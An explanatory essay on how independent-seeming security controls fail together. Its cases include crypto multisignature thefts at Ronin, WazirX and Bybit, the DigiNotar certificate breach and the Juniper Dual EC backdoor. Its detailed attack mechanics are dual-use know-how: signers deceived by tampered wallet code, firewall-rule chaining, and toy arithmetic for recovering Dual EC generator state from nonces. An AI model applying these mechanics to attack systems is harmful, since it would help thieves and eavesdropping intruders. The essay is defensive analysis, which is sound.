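At Multichain one account controlled every signer, and at Bitfinex the attacker probably used the exchange's own credentials to get its cosigner to approve the theft. The thieves who robbed Ronin, WazirX and Bybit needed signatures from several keys, and at least some of the key holders were different people. The published accounts describe these people as victims, not accomplices. These cases may show that honest, separate signers can still fail together if they depend on one display, one supplier or one forgotten permission.

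A single intrusion cannot empty a wallet that needs *k* signatures if nothing the signers share can produce *k* signatures. In a three-of-five wallet, for example, no more than two signers should rely on the same software, so the five need at least three different programs. The same limit applies to the companies that run signers and the manufacturers that supply their devices.

### Ronin's four validators and an old permission

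Ronin is a blockchain used by the online game Axie Infinity. Its bridge to Ethereum, a larger blockchain, released money when five of its nine validators signed. A validator is a server that checks transactions and approves them with its own key. The game company Sky Mavis ran four of the nine, one fewer than it needed to release money alone.

The Axie DAO, a separate organisation connected with the game, ran another. In November 2021 Sky Mavis was struggling to serve a huge number of users and asked the DAO to help it distribute free transactions. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), the DAO put Sky Mavis on a list that let it sign various transactions on the DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody removed Sky Mavis from the list.

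An attacker later deceived a Sky Mavis employee, entered the company's systems and took over its four validators. Ronin's post-mortem, *Back to Building*, says the attacker then obtained the DAO's signature through a Sky Mavis server that handled free transactions. On 23 March 2022, the attacker took 173,600 ether (Ethereum's currency) and 25.5 million USDC in two withdrawals. Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals and noticed the theft only on 29 March, when a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether. UPI (2022) quotes an FBI statement that put the loss at $620 million and attributed it to Lazarus Group and APT38, hacking groups linked to North Korea.

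The *Community Alert* also describes all five private keys as hacked, but if the old permission could produce the DAO's signature, the attacker did not need to steal the DAO's key and could have used that signature to approve the theft even if the key was secure.

On paper, the nine validators had as many as six operators: Sky Mavis, the DAO and up to four others. The attacker had to break into only one, Sky Mavis. Even without the old permission, an attacker inside Sky Mavis would have needed just one more signature. If the attacker had an independent 10% chance of breaking into each of the other five validators, the chance of getting that signature would have been about 41%, whereas the permission made it certain.

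After the theft, Sky Mavis raised the threshold to eight. In the same example, an attacker who held Sky Mavis's four validators would then need four of the other five, and the chance would fall to about 0.05%. The company had originally chosen a threshold of five because some validators fell behind or got stuck. Withdrawals could then continue with up to four validators out of action, compared with only one under the new threshold.

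Sky Mavis said the root cause was the small number of validators, and planned to have 21 within three months and eventually more than 100. As at Multichain, extra validators would help only if other parties ran them. The signing threshold would also have to rise with their number. Adding validators would not have removed the DAO's permission, which someone had to find and revoke.

### How a false screen produces a valid signature

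At WazirX and Bybit, staff approved transactions they did not intend to make. In the simplified method from the Multichain example, signing a payment meant multiplying its number by the key, 7, modulo 26. Suppose a signer sees payment 3 on the screen and approves it, but altered software sends the number 5 to the device that holds the key. The device calculates 7 × 5 = 35, or 9 modulo 26, which is a genuine signature for payment 5.

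A server that expected payment 3 would check for the signature 21 and reject the 9. (With real signatures, the server can check this without knowing the key.) But anyone who kept a copy of the rejected signature can still submit it later with payment 5, for which it is valid. If the wallet needs three signatures, the attacker must trick three people into signing the same false payment, which is much easier if they all use the same software.

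### WazirX and Liminal blame each other

The Indian exchange WazirX lost about $235 million on 18 July 2024. Its wallet was a smart contract, a program on a blockchain, that required signatures from four of six keys. WazirX's staff held five keys, and Liminal, a Singapore custody company, held the sixth. Four WazirX signers could therefore have spent the money without Liminal. According to PYMNTS, the companies typically used three WazirX signatures and one from Liminal, and WazirX also kept a list of approved destinations.

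The most detailed account is *Update on WazirX Incident* by Liminal, one of the two companies in dispute. According to Liminal, two WazirX employees each tried to send tokens, and its system rejected both attempts because the signed data did not match the transaction the system had prepared. A third employee then approved what looked like an ordinary transfer. Liminal also signed it with its key, but the blockchain rejected the transfer because the third employee's signature did not match.

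Liminal believes that by then the attacker had three valid WazirX signatures for a different transaction. The attacker submitted them, and Liminal added the fourth with its key. WazirX suspects that this transaction gave the attacker control of the wallet, which would have made further signatures unnecessary.

Liminal blames three compromised devices at WazirX. It says its key signs once the required client signatures have arrived, and that the attacker sent legitimate transaction details to its policy checks. If so, its software checked one set of details while its key signed another. Liminal was a separate company with a separate key, but in practice the other three signatures were enough to obtain its own, much as was probably the case with BitGo at Bitfinex. If Liminal had refused to sign anything more after the first mismatch, it might have stopped the theft, because the attacker would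 still have been one signature short.

WazirX says that Liminal's interface displayed one transaction while its staff signed another. Inc42's *WazirX's Crypto Heist* reports the exchange's preliminary finding that the attack probably came from Liminal's infrastructure. WazirX also says that the destination was not on the approved list, so Liminal's system should have blocked the transaction. Liminal replied that the incident began outside its systems.

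Forensic investigators did not settle the dispute. CoinGape's *Liminal Denies Blame For $230M WazirX Hack Despite Forensic Probe* reports WazirX's claim that Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, examined WazirX's laptops and found no compromise. Inc42's *WazirX Hack* reports that Grant Thornton, an accountancy firm hired by Liminal, found no evidence that the attack originated in Liminal's web application. Both findings could be accurate if the attacker removed the traces or used a system that neither firm examined.

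In both accounts, an attacker who had compromised one company could obtain all four signatures. In one, an intruder inside WazirX collected three signatures and Liminal then added the fourth. In the other, a fault at Liminal misled three WazirX employees and also affected Liminal's own check.

The official attribution is less direct than for Ronin. The United States, South Korea and Japan issued a joint statement in January 2025, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In it, the United States and South Korea, but not Japan, attributed the theft to North Korea on the basis of industry analysis.

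### Bybit's signers and Safe's website

Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, kept ether in a cold wallet, which is meant to keep its keys offline. On 21 February 2025 its staff used the website of Safe, a popular multisignature wallet, to begin a routine transfer to top up a connected wallet. The transfer needed at least three signers. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, explain that the signers thought they were approving this transfer but gave the attackers control of the wallet's program. The attackers took 401,347 ether and other assets, worth approximately $1.5 billion in total according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

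The attackers had compromised a Safe developer's computer and used it to alter the code that the website sent to users. The altered code changed a transaction only when Bybit's signers were using the cold wallet. After each signature, it restored the details of the original transfer, so Rivas and colleagues infer that the next signer also saw the expected payment. If the signers had phoned each other to compare screens, they could have found that all the screens matched.

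Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) reported that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in Safe's smart contracts or source code. Reviewing the published code would probably not have exposed the attack, because the attackers had tampered with the code users received.

It is much clearer who was at fault at Bybit than at WazirX. Safe's team acknowledged that the attackers had come through a Safe developer's machine, although this was damaging to Safe. Its statement agrees with an interim report by the security company Sygnia, which Bybit released. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) describes the report.

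On the day of the theft, *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, gave a different explanation, suggesting that the attackers had compromised several signers' devices. This was a reasonable guess, since infected laptops and an altered website can both make people sign something other than what they see. For the same reason, the mismatched signatures at WazirX do not prove that its employees' devices were at fault. Liminal has compared the WazirX theft to one at Radiant Capital, another cryptocurrency business, where three signers also used hardware devices and saw transactions fail, but the resemblance supports Liminal's account less than it might seem to.

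Bybit's case also weakens Liminal's argument that it was not to blame because its other customers were unharmed. Ledger Insights' *Bybit crypto hack* notes that other Safe users would have loaded the same altered code, but the attackers did not target them. These two arguments do not clear Liminal, but their weakness does not show that it was to blame.

### Why the hardware devices did not help

Bybit's signers had a second display on the hardware devices that held their keys. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, cites an expert from the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis who said the signers approved the transaction without checking its full details on that display.

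Blaming this entirely on carelessness would be unfair. Rivas and colleagues found that some hardware devices could have displayed the transaction's fields, but that the crucial part was code that people cannot easily read. The altered transaction was of an unusual type, but Bybit had deliberately approved a similar one in January, so a signer who noticed the type might still have had no reason to stop.

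Bybit also had an automated system to detect suspicious withdrawals. The transaction that enabled the theft looked like a transfer of zero tokens but changed the wallet's program, so a check for unusually large payments could have missed it.

Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident* concludes that multisignature cold wallets are not secure if attackers can deceive the signers. Trail of Bits recommends keeping signing equipment disconnected from other networks. That makes keys harder to steal, but Bybit's attackers got the signatures they needed without stealing any keys. Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler wallet program that can make only the kinds of payment its owner needs, with details that signers can read. They also suggest having the company's own software check every transaction against fixed rules. This check is independent only if the software examines the actual data to be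 signed and Safe's website cannot change the rules.

| | Ronin | WazirX | Bybit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures needed | 5 of 9 | 4 of 6 | At least 3 |
| Who held the keys | Sky Mavis held 4, the Axie DAO 1 and others 4 | WazirX held 5, Liminal 1 | Bybit's authorised signers |
| What could produce enough signatures | Sky Mavis's systems, with the old permission | WazirX's devices or Liminal's systems, depending on whose account is right | Safe's website |
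| Independent parties the attacker had to defeat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss | $620 million | About $235 million | About $1.5 billion |
| Official attribution | North Korea, by the FBI | North Korea, by the United States and South Korea | North Korea, by the FBI |

If the attributions to North Korea are right, these three cases are not independent evidence of how attackers behave. Trail of Bits describes a North Korean operation that approaches several employees of a company at once, often with invented job offers, and improves its tools after each success. A group like this will look for companies with a weakness it already knows how to exploit. Signers who share an employer are also more exposed to a single campaign than signers at unrelated companies.

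### Drift, Kelp and control above the keys

Approvals signed in advance led to another large loss in 2026. *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, describes the theft of about $285 million from the Drift exchange on 1 April. The attackers posed as a trading firm, met people from Drift at conferences and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. They then obtained pre-signed approvals from Drift's Security Council, which had administrative powers over the exchange. Drift's rules required no waiting period before changes took effect. As with the Axie DAO's permission, the attackers could use the approvals for purposes the signers had not intended. An expiry date would have limited the danger in both cases.

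Less than three weeks later, on 18 April, attackers took about $292 million from Kelp DAO's bridge. The bridge issued tokens that were supposed to represent ether held on another blockchain. It accepted messages about that ether once a single verifier had confirmed them, and the attackers got the verifier to confirm a false one. Because the bridge required only one verifier, Kelp belongs with the failures of a single trusted party.

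Its aftermath is more relevant to separate signers. The thieves moved 30,766 of the stolen ether, worth about $71 million, to Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum. Only they had the private key to the address, but on 21 April Arbitrum's Security Council moved the money without it. The council could make an emergency change to the network's program if nine of its 12 members approved. It added a function that imitated a transaction from the thieves' address, used it once and removed it immediately. According to Travers Smith, a council member described long debates beforehand, and law enforcement contributed to the decision.

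The council was helping to recover stolen money, but it had the same general kind of power that Bybit's attackers obtained. Whoever can change the program that interprets signatures can move the money without the keys. Assessing whether an account's key holders are independent therefore also requires finding out who can change the program and whether those people are independent of each other.

### Several keys from one manufacturer

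When separate signers use devices from the same manufacturer, a flaw in those devices can undermine them all without anyone being deceived. In late July 2026, thieves began emptying bitcoin wallets whose owners had created their keys on Coldcard, a hardware device made by the Canadian company Coinkite. *Bitcoin owners rocked by $116 million hack* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that a 2021 update had made the devices' recovery phrases partly predictable. A recovery phrase is a list of words from which the owner can recreate the keys. The thieves could guess likely phrases on their own computers without touching the devices.

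By 3 August, unidentified thieves had taken about 1,816 bitcoin from more than 5,200 addresses. One sweep emptied about 500 single-signature wallets in 25 minutes. The thefts are good evidence that the devices were unsafe, but Grigera Naón does not report any multisignature wallet failing, so they do not establish that several keys failed together.

Such a failure is possible in principle. Suppose a wallet needs two of three keys, and a faulty device chooses each key from a list of one million. An attacker who must guess two keys at the same time has a trillion combinations to try, but one who can test each key separately needs at most two million guesses. The second key then only doubles the work, even if the owners are strangers in different countries. To be safe from one manufacturer's mistake, the owners would need devices from three manufacturers that did not share the faulty component.

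### Counting thefts without counting wallets

These cases are well known because the signers failed, so they don't show how often separate signers fail together. Grigera Naón cites TRM Labs' count of 207 attacks on cryptocurrency businesses and users in six months, the most the firm has recorded in any half-year. That figure covers many kinds of attack, and there is no matching count of the multisignature wallets and bridges that were in use and lost nothing.

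Losses are an even poorer guide to how often attacks happen. TRM Labs put them at about $972 million for those six months, compared with $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025, when there were fewer attacks. The Bybit theft alone equaled about two-thirds of that $2.3 billion.

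## How did one intruder reach all eight certificate servers at DigiNotar?

The Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar had a weakness inside its own network similar to the one at Bybit, where one altered website misled every signer. DigiNotar's eight servers issued certificates for different groups of customers, including websites, the Dutch state, lawyers and taxi drivers, but the same administrators could control them all. In the summer of 2011 an intruder gained that control.

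DigiNotar began in 1998 as a collaboration between notaries and later became a subsidiary of the security company VASCO. Fox-IT, a Dutch security company, investigated the break-in, first for DigiNotar and then also for the interior ministry. Most of what follows comes from its final report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012). The report uses "intruder" without claiming that only one person was involved.

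### From the website to the protected servers

DigiNotar had divided its network into 24 segments and used a firewall to control the connections between them. Customers applied for certificates through a web server in an outer segment, and a program in the protected segment later collected the applications, so the web server did not need to contact the certificate servers. Those servers were in a locked room that staff entered with a hand scan and a PIN.

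On 17 June 2011 the intruder took over two web servers that ran outdated software with known flaws. The same day, the intruder reached a database server in the office network. One of the web servers had a file containing the username and password for that database, and the firewall let the two machines communicate. The intruder probably used this password, but the investigators did not confirm this.

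By 29 June the intruder was scanning for a way further into the network. The first suspicious traffic inside the protected segment came on 1 July from a workstation used to produce certificates. Such workstations could reach both the records in the office network and the certificate servers, which made them an obvious route between the two. Fox-IT never examined this workstation, so how the intruder got into the protected segment remains unknown.

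The intruder then spent more than a week experimenting with the certificate software. The first forgery, a certificate for Google's websites, dates from the afternoon of 10 July. By midnight the intruder had forged 283 certificates, followed by another 124 on 18 July and 124 more on 20 July.

### Why 24 segments did not separate eight servers

The firewall had 156 rules, including many exceptions that allowed traffic between network segments. Each exception could be reasonable by itself, since a website may need to connect to a database and a workstation may need to connect to a certificate server. But an intruder who takes over one machine after another can combine these exceptions into a route that no single rule allows.

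The intruder also used compromised machines as relays. A firewall that blocks incoming connections may still let an internal machine connect to the outside, and data can then travel in both directions. The intruder's programs used such connections to carry remote-desktop sessions, which let a user view and control a distant computer. The intruder could therefore work on the certificate servers without entering the locked room.

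The most serious weakness was in how administrators logged in to the servers. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"* (Prins, 2011), Fox-IT's interim report, found that all the certificate servers belonged to one Windows domain, a group of computers with common accounts, so one username and password gave access to all of them. The password was weak enough to find by automated guessing.

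This shared access is also part of the evidence that the intruder reached all eight servers. Hoogstraaten and colleagues conclude that all eight were compromised, but their list of affected machines includes only six, leaving out the servers for the bar association and for testing. Their conclusion is still reasonable, because they count a system as compromised once nobody can guarantee its integrity, and the intruder had administrator rights on both of the missing servers.

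DigiNotar kept seven standby certificate servers at a second site. From 1 July the firewall recorded suspicious connections from that site to the main one, which could mean the intruder had a foothold there too. Fox-IT did not investigate the second site thoroughly.

### Keys that the intruder could use but not copy

Administrator rights alone were not enough to forge a certificate. The private keys were in a hardware security module, a device that signs with keys but does not release them unencrypted. To activate a key, an employee had to insert a smartcard into the module and enter a PIN.

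The module made the keys hard to steal, but once an employee had activated a key, anyone who controlled the server could request signatures from it. Like Bybit's attackers, the intruder needed only signatures and didn't have to steal the keys.

DigiNotar also required two employees to check each ordinary certificate application. They recorded their approval in an administrative database, and the certificate software then signed the resulting request automatically. The intruder submitted requests directly to that software, so the two employees never saw them.

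Investigators could tell that many keys were active because six of the eight servers were automatically producing signed lists of revoked certificates, which certificate authorities publish regularly. A server can sign these lists only with an active key.

The clearest exception was the authority for CCV, which handled electronic payments in shops. Its smartcard had reportedly been in a vault throughout the intrusion. The intruder controlled the CCV server and used it to collect passwords, but could not have issued CCV certificates while the key was inactive. The investigators accepted this account, but it depends on DigiNotar's word because the company had no records of when staff had used the smartcards.

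A vault is practical only for keys that staff seldom need. The CCV server's database contained 36 certificates, compared with 46,101 on the server for public websites. However, the server for DigiNotar's own root certificates had only 73, and its keys were also active. DigiNotar could probably have kept those cards in a vault as well and taken them out only to sign something.

### Why clean logs proved nothing

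The certificate servers stored their logs on their own disks, where the intruder could alter or delete them. A suspicious entry could still indicate a forgery, but an authority was not necessarily safe just because its logs had none.

In September 2011 Prins reported that the logs of the server for government certificates had passed an integrity check and that nothing appeared to have been deleted. The final report found that somebody, presumably the intruder, had switched off logging on that server for eight hours on 2 July. The check could only verify existing entries, so it could not show what the server did while logging was off. The intruder could also have copied the logs and databases, issued certificates, and then restored the old copies.

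Fox-IT therefore looked for serial numbers that matched no known certificate, and found 236. Software errors or abandoned requests could explain some of them. But one belonged to the false Google certificate, and investigators found that number only in a deleted file they recovered.

| Server | Used for | Automatic revocation lists (a sign of active keys) | Evidence of forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
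| Public | Websites | Yes | 446 rogue certificates and 203 unexplained serial numbers |
| Relation | Notaries and other large clients | Yes | 85 rogue certificates |
| Qualified | Government certificates and legal signatures | Yes | 2 unexplained serial numbers |
| Root | DigiNotar's root certificates | Yes | 7 unexplained serial numbers |
| Taxi | Registration of taxi drivers | None found | 24 unexplained serial numbers |
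| Nova | Dutch bar association | Yes | None found |
| Test | Testing | Yes | None found |
| CCV | Payments in shops | None found | None found |

Even certificates that seemed older than the break-in were unsafe, because the software may have been able to create a certificate with the same serial number and dates as a genuine one but a different key. The investigators concluded that they could rule out forgery only for the CCV authority.

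Records kept on other machines were more helpful. The firewall's logs were on a separate server and showed much of the intruder's route, though not what the certificate servers had signed. The hardware module kept its own log but lost it whenever somebody switched the module off. The manufacturer recommended sending this log to another server, but DigiNotar had not done so. Certificate Transparency, the public logging system that later exposed WoSign's false dates, keeps a record that an intruder at one authority cannot erase.

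### The 531 certificates and the 298,140 addresses

Fox-IT recognised the 531 rogue certificates by their conspicuous names, such as Google, Skype, Facebook, the CIA and Israel's Mossad, so the total is a minimum. Of these certificates, 344 contained a domain name, but many names were repeated and only 46 were different. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* incorrectly gives 344 as the number of domain names.

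The other 187 certificates had names such as "VeriSign Root CA". A real root certificate would have let the intruder create more certificates without DigiNotar's servers. None of the 333 rogue certificates that investigators recovered was marked as able to issue others, though some software ignores that marking.

In August attackers used the Google certificate to impersonate Google's websites to people in Iran. They most likely planted false entries in the directory servers that tell browsers where to find a website. Victims could have exposed their emails and passwords, and an attacker who can read someone's email can often reset that person's other passwords. Fox-IT had no data from Google to show how many accounts the attackers entered.

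The common figure of 300,000 affected users comes from a count of internet addresses. Many browsers ask the issuing authority whether it has revoked a certificate, and between 30 July and 29 August DigiNotar's server answered 654,313 such queries about the false Google certificate, from 298,140 addresses. The number of people may differ, because a whole office may share one address and one person may use several. Older browsers such as Internet Explorer 6 sent no queries, and *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, adds that attackers could have blocked or faked the queries.

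It is much more certain that the attack was aimed at Iran. About 95% of the addresses were in Iran according to the final report, down from more than 99% in the interim report. A sample of the rest consisted mainly of services that relay traffic for users elsewhere, so many of those users may also have been in Iran.

### The Comodo breach and the intruder's boasts

In March 2011, somebody obtained nine false certificates by breaking into Italian partners of Comodo, a much larger certificate authority. Investigators of that breach found a Persian phrase that supposedly means "I will sacrifice my soul for my leader". The same phrase appeared in a script on one of DigiNotar's certificate servers. This suggests that the same person wrote it both times, but somebody who knew of the phrase could have copied it.

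An internet user called ComodoHacker gave stronger evidence of involvement in the DigiNotar attack by signing a program with the false Google certificate. This required the certificate's private key, so the user had either taken part in the attack or obtained the key from someone who had.

That signature does not support the hacker's other claims. According to IEEE Spectrum, the self-described Comodo hacker said he was 21 and had also broken into the certificate authority GlobalSign and three others. GlobalSign stopped issuing certificates, investigated internally and then resumed. The investigation was not independent, but the hacker's claim did not prove a breach either. DigiNotar's servers had produced 20 certificates in the name "GlobalSign Root CA". They show only that the intruder chose that name.

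The hacker also said he wanted to punish the Netherlands for its soldiers' conduct at Srebrenica in 1995. That motive is hard to reconcile with an attack on Iranian email users.

Technical evidence links the intruder to Iran. The intruder usually connected through machines in other countries, but on 24 July apparently forgot and corrected the mistake five seconds later. The exposed IP address belonged to an Iranian broadband customer. Somebody had used the same address on 10 July to test a false Yahoo certificate less than two hours after it was created. The press suspected the Iranian government, but the address does not show who was giving orders.

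### The cost to the Dutch government and DigiNotar

DigiNotar discovered some of the forged certificates on 19 July and revoked them, but did not promptly tell its customers or the government. It missed the false Google certificate, which an Iranian user noticed in late August. On 30 August VASCO predicted that the breach would have little effect on DigiNotar's website-certificate business, and DigiNotar claimed that government sites were not at risk.

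Within days, Fox-IT found that the intruder had reached the server for government certificates. On 3 September the Dutch government announced that it no longer trusted DigiNotar and took control of its operations. Government services used the company's certificates for citizens' logins and for registering vehicles and property. IEEE Spectrum cites a Wall Street Journal report that the government in effect told its 17 million citizens to go back to pen and paper.

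The Dutch telecommunications regulator ended DigiNotar's registration for legally recognised signatures on 14 September, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September. The government certificates were not revoked until 28 September, and most of the others not until November. The tax administration kept some in use with extra safeguards. DigiNotar's yearly independent audits had not prevented the intrusion, and ENISA suggested that audit schemes might need revision.

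After the bankruptcy, VASCO said that its systems and DigiNotar's were "completely separated", but DigiNotar's firewall settings included a segment for a connection to VASCO's network. Fox-IT's findings do not indicate that the intruder used this connection. If it was still active, however, VASCO overstated the separation.

Comodo survived its breach, which the technology-policy blog Freedom to Tinker described as more contained than DigiNotar's. The DigiNotar intruder had reached all the core certificate servers. Comodo's size may also have helped it survive. It issued about a quarter of the world's website certificates, and ENISA suggested that authorities of that size might be too large to fail.

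### Separate servers and separate companies

Better internal separation would probably have helped the Dutch government more than it helped Google's users. Suppose the intruder had a 10% chance of guessing the shared password, which gave access to all eight servers. If each server had its own unrelated password, also with a 10% chance of being guessed, the chance of guessing all eight would be one in 100 million, but the chance of guessing at least one would be about 57%. If browsers trusted certificates from all eight servers, the intruder would need only one to forge a Google certificate. Separate passwords would then have limited the damage to DigiNotar's other customers but made it easier to attack Google's users.

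Website certificates have the same weakness across companies. According to ENISA, browsers trusted about 600 certificate authorities at the time. MIT Technology Review's *Fake Certificates Reveal Flaws in the Internet's Security* cites an analysis by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that found authorities in around 50 countries. Any of those countries might force an authority to issue false certificates.

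DigiNotar's failure is therefore weak evidence about secrets that an attacker can get only by breaking into several particular companies. Even if the same person broke into both Comodo and DigiNotar, that person could choose the easiest targets from hundreds of certificate authorities. An attacker who can break into 1% of companies could expect to find six victims among 600. If a secret is split between two particular companies that are effectively independent, the same attacker has a one in 10,000 chance of breaking into both.

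The case is far more informative about secrets divided inside one company. If DigiNotar had split a key into eight shares, one on each server, the intruder could have used administrator rights to reach all of them. The shares would have needed separate administrators, as they would have at Multichain. CCV's smartcard reportedly gave better protection because the intruder could not remove it from a vault over the network.

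## How could outsiders read traffic through Juniper's firewalls?

In 2012 an intruder changed a constant in the source code of ScreenOS, the operating system of the NetScreen firewalls made by the American company Juniper Networks. Juniper delivered the altered software to its own customers, so the intruder did not need to touch their machines. Anyone who knew the secret number behind the new constant could then decrypt traffic just by recording it. Juniper disclosed the tampering in December 2015.

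Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) reports that NetScreen's customers included major banks, nine of the ten largest telecommunications companies and the US Department of Defense.

### What the random numbers protect

A NetScreen firewall also runs VPNs, which encrypt traffic between, for example, a branch office and headquarters. The two ends first agree on a shared secret through a Diffie–Hellman exchange. Suppose both use the public base 2 and work modulo 101. The firewall picks the secret number 98 and sends 76, the remainder when 2⁹⁸ is divided by 101. The branch office picks 3 and sends 2³ = 8. The firewall then raises 8 to the power 98, the office raises 76 to the power 3, and both get 30, from which they derive their encryption keys.

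An eavesdropper sees only 76 and 8. With numbers this small, trying every power would reveal the secret, but real devices use numbers far too large for that. Anyone who learns the 98 can repeat the firewall's calculation and get the key.

The firewall takes such secrets from a pseudorandom number generator, a program that starts with a secret number, called its state, and calculates a series of numbers that look random. The same generator supplies the nonce, a random number that gives each session different keys and that the firewall sends unencrypted. Sending it this way is safe as long as it reveals nothing about the generator's other numbers.

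### Dual EC step by step

ScreenOS used a generator called Dual EC, which works with points on an elliptic curve. Each point is a pair of numbers, *x* and *y*, that satisfies the curve's equation. A rule defines how to add two points, and adding a point to itself repeatedly multiplies it by a whole number. Nobody has published a practical way to reverse this multiplication, by finding *s* from the points Q and *s*Q, on the curve that ScreenOS used.

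Dual EC uses two public points, P and Q. It calculates *s*Q from its current state, *s*, and outputs most of that point's *x*-coordinate. It also calculates *s*P, whose *x*-coordinate becomes the next state.

P is always some multiple of Q, so there is a number *d* for which P = *d*Q. Someone who knows *d* can multiply the output point *s*Q by it to get *d* × *s*Q = *s* × *d*Q = *s*P, which gives the next state and therefore every later output. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft cryptographers, pointed out this weakness in 2007.

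The method is easier to follow with ordinary numbers modulo 101 in place of points. Let Q be 5 and *d* be 7, so P is 7 × 5 = 35. If the state is 45, the generator outputs 45 × 5 = 225, which is 23 modulo 101. Its next state is 45 × 35 = 1,575, which reduces to 60. From 60 it outputs 60 × 5 = 300, which reduces to 98.

Suppose the firewall publishes 23 as its nonce and uses 98 as its secret in the key exchange. An eavesdropper who knows the 7 calculates 7 × 23 = 161, which is 60 modulo 101. That is the new state, and the eavesdropper uses it to calculate the secret, 98, and then the shared number, 30. In this example anyone could find the 7 by division, because ordinary numbers lack the curve's protection.

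### Guessing the missing bytes

An *x*-coordinate on this curve takes up 32 bytes, and Dual EC leaves two of them out of its output. Two bytes have 65,536 possible values, so an attacker can try them all. About half of the resulting numbers are not the *x*-coordinate of any point on the curve. For each of the others, the attacker multiplies the corresponding point by *d*, calculates the next output and compares it with the real one.

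ScreenOS made this comparison possible by producing 32 bytes at a time, 30 from one point and two from the next. Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues found in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* that more than three candidates very rarely pass the comparison.

In the example, suppose the generator hides the first digit of each output, so the eavesdropper sees a 3 and then an 8. The first output could be 3, 13, 23 and so on up to 93. The next output would then be 4, 51, 98, 44, 91, 37, 84, 30, 77 or 23, in that order. Only 98 ends in 8, so the first output was 23.

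Each further missing byte multiplies the work by 256. An attacker who sees 26 bytes of the coordinate has about 280 trillion candidates to try, which is about the practical limit according to Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*. With only 20 bytes, there would be 2⁹⁶ candidates, far too many to try.

### A second generator that never ran

In October 2013, after leaked documents had renewed suspicion of Dual EC, Juniper told customers that ScreenOS had two safeguards. It used its own Q instead of the standard one, and it passed Dual EC's output through a second generator, X9.31. The second safeguard should have been enough, because the attack needs raw Dual EC output and X9.31 would have scrambled it.

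Checkoway and colleagues reconstructed readable code from the ScreenOS software and found that X9.31 never ran in the default configuration. The program was supposed to fill a 32-byte block with X9.31 output, eight bytes at a time. A counter of the bytes filled was meant to start at 0, and the program was to continue until it reached 32.

Before filling the block, however, the program ran a routine that fetched 32 bytes from Dual EC as fresh starting values for X9.31. This routine used the same counter and left it at 32, its limit, so the program skipped X9.31 altogether. The routine had also put the Dual EC bytes in the memory from which the rest of the device read finished random numbers, so the device used them unchanged.

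The previous version, ScreenOS 6.1, did not have this fault. Its counter belonged only to the code that filled the block, and the software drew starting values from another source once every 10,000 calls. Juniper changed all of this in version 6.2, which was released in October 2008 and also introduced Dual EC.

The fault could have been an honest mistake, since programmers sometimes reuse a variable carelessly. Several experienced researchers suspected a bug in this routine but overlooked it until another researcher, Willem Pinckaers, pointed it out. A fault this hard to spot would be a good place to hide sabotage, but no one can tell from the software alone what its programmers intended.

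### A nonce long enough to give the state away

Attackers could have done little with raw Dual EC output if they had seen only a small part of it. ScreenOS 6.1 sent 20-byte nonces, the length most such devices used, according to an internet-wide scan. Version 6.2 lengthened them to 32 bytes, which exposed 30 bytes of one coordinate. The researchers knew of no cryptographic advantage to nonces longer than 20 bytes.

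An attacker who sees a nonce can calculate the generator's later outputs but not its earlier ones, so the attack also required the firewall to generate its key-exchange secret after the nonce. Version 6.2 also began preparing nonces in advance and refilled its stock of nonces before its stock of secrets, so a nonce could come before its secret even though the code seemed to generate the secret first. After a restart with one VPN configured, the first four numbers became nonces and the next two became secrets. The first connection then used number 1 as its nonce and number 5 as its secret, so an attacker could calculate the secret from the nonce.

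As a result, an eavesdropper could often decrypt a connection without recording any other traffic. Without the stock of nonces Juniper introduced, the eavesdropper would have had to observe several connections.

Checkoway and colleagues tested this on a Juniper device they had bought. They installed a Q for which they knew *d*, set up three kinds of VPN connection, and decrypted each one from its own recorded traffic. With IKEv1, the older version of the key-exchange protocol, an attacker also had to guess any password the two ends shared, so a strong password kept the connection secure. The password gave no such protection with the newer IKEv2.

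### Three values of Q

The NSA's influence on the standard, Juniper's decision to use Dual EC, and the intruder's change each involved a different value of Q and are supported by different evidence.

| Value of Q | Who chose it | When ScreenOS used it | Who knew the matching *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The standard's | The NSA | Never | Probably the NSA, though nobody has proved it publicly |
| Juniper's | Juniper, by a method it has not disclosed | From October 2008, and again after the patch of December 2015 | Unknown, possibly nobody |
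| The intruder's | Whoever changed the code | In releases from August 2012 to December 2015 | Presumably the intruder |

Kelsey (2015), a NIST cryptographer, acknowledged in the presentation *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* that NIST and the NSA wrote the standards together and that the NSA provided Dual EC. A January 2021 letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Stephen Lynch, cites a NIST account that the NSA claimed in 2005 to have chosen Q in a "secure, classified way". That would have kept others from learning *d*, but gave them no assurance that the NSA did not know it.

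In 2013, newspapers reported on NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden that strongly suggested the agency had deliberately built the weakness into Dual EC. Reuters' *Spy Agency Ducks Questions About ‘Back Doors’ in Tech Products* (2020) reports that the security company RSA had accepted a $10 million contract to include Dual EC in a widely used product. RSA denied knowingly installing a backdoor.

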